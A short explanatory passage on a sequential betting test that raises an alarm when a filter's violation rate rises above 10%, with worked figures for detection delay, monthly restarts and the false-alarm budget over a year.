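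The betting method from Kotte's comparison of bounds suits this better, because the number of checks doesn't affect its error rate. The gambler now bets that the violation rate is above the limit. With a stake of 1, each clean output multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.9 and each violation by 1.9. If every released output has at most a 10% chance of being a violation, wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the team can check after every label and raise an alarm if wealth reaches 10. The alarm takes roughly 50 labels at a true rate of 20%, and roughly 20 labels at 30%.

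The alarm reacts more slowly after the filter has done well for a long time, because wealth shrinks during that period. After 200 labels at a true rate of 5%, a rise to 20% would take about 360 more labels to detect. Restarting the game every month avoids this, but each restart brings its own 10% chance of a false alarm. A team that wants at most a 10% chance over a year can divide it among the 12 games by raising the alarm only when wealth reaches 120. At a true rate of 20%, that takes about 110 labels, or nearly four weeks at 30 a week.
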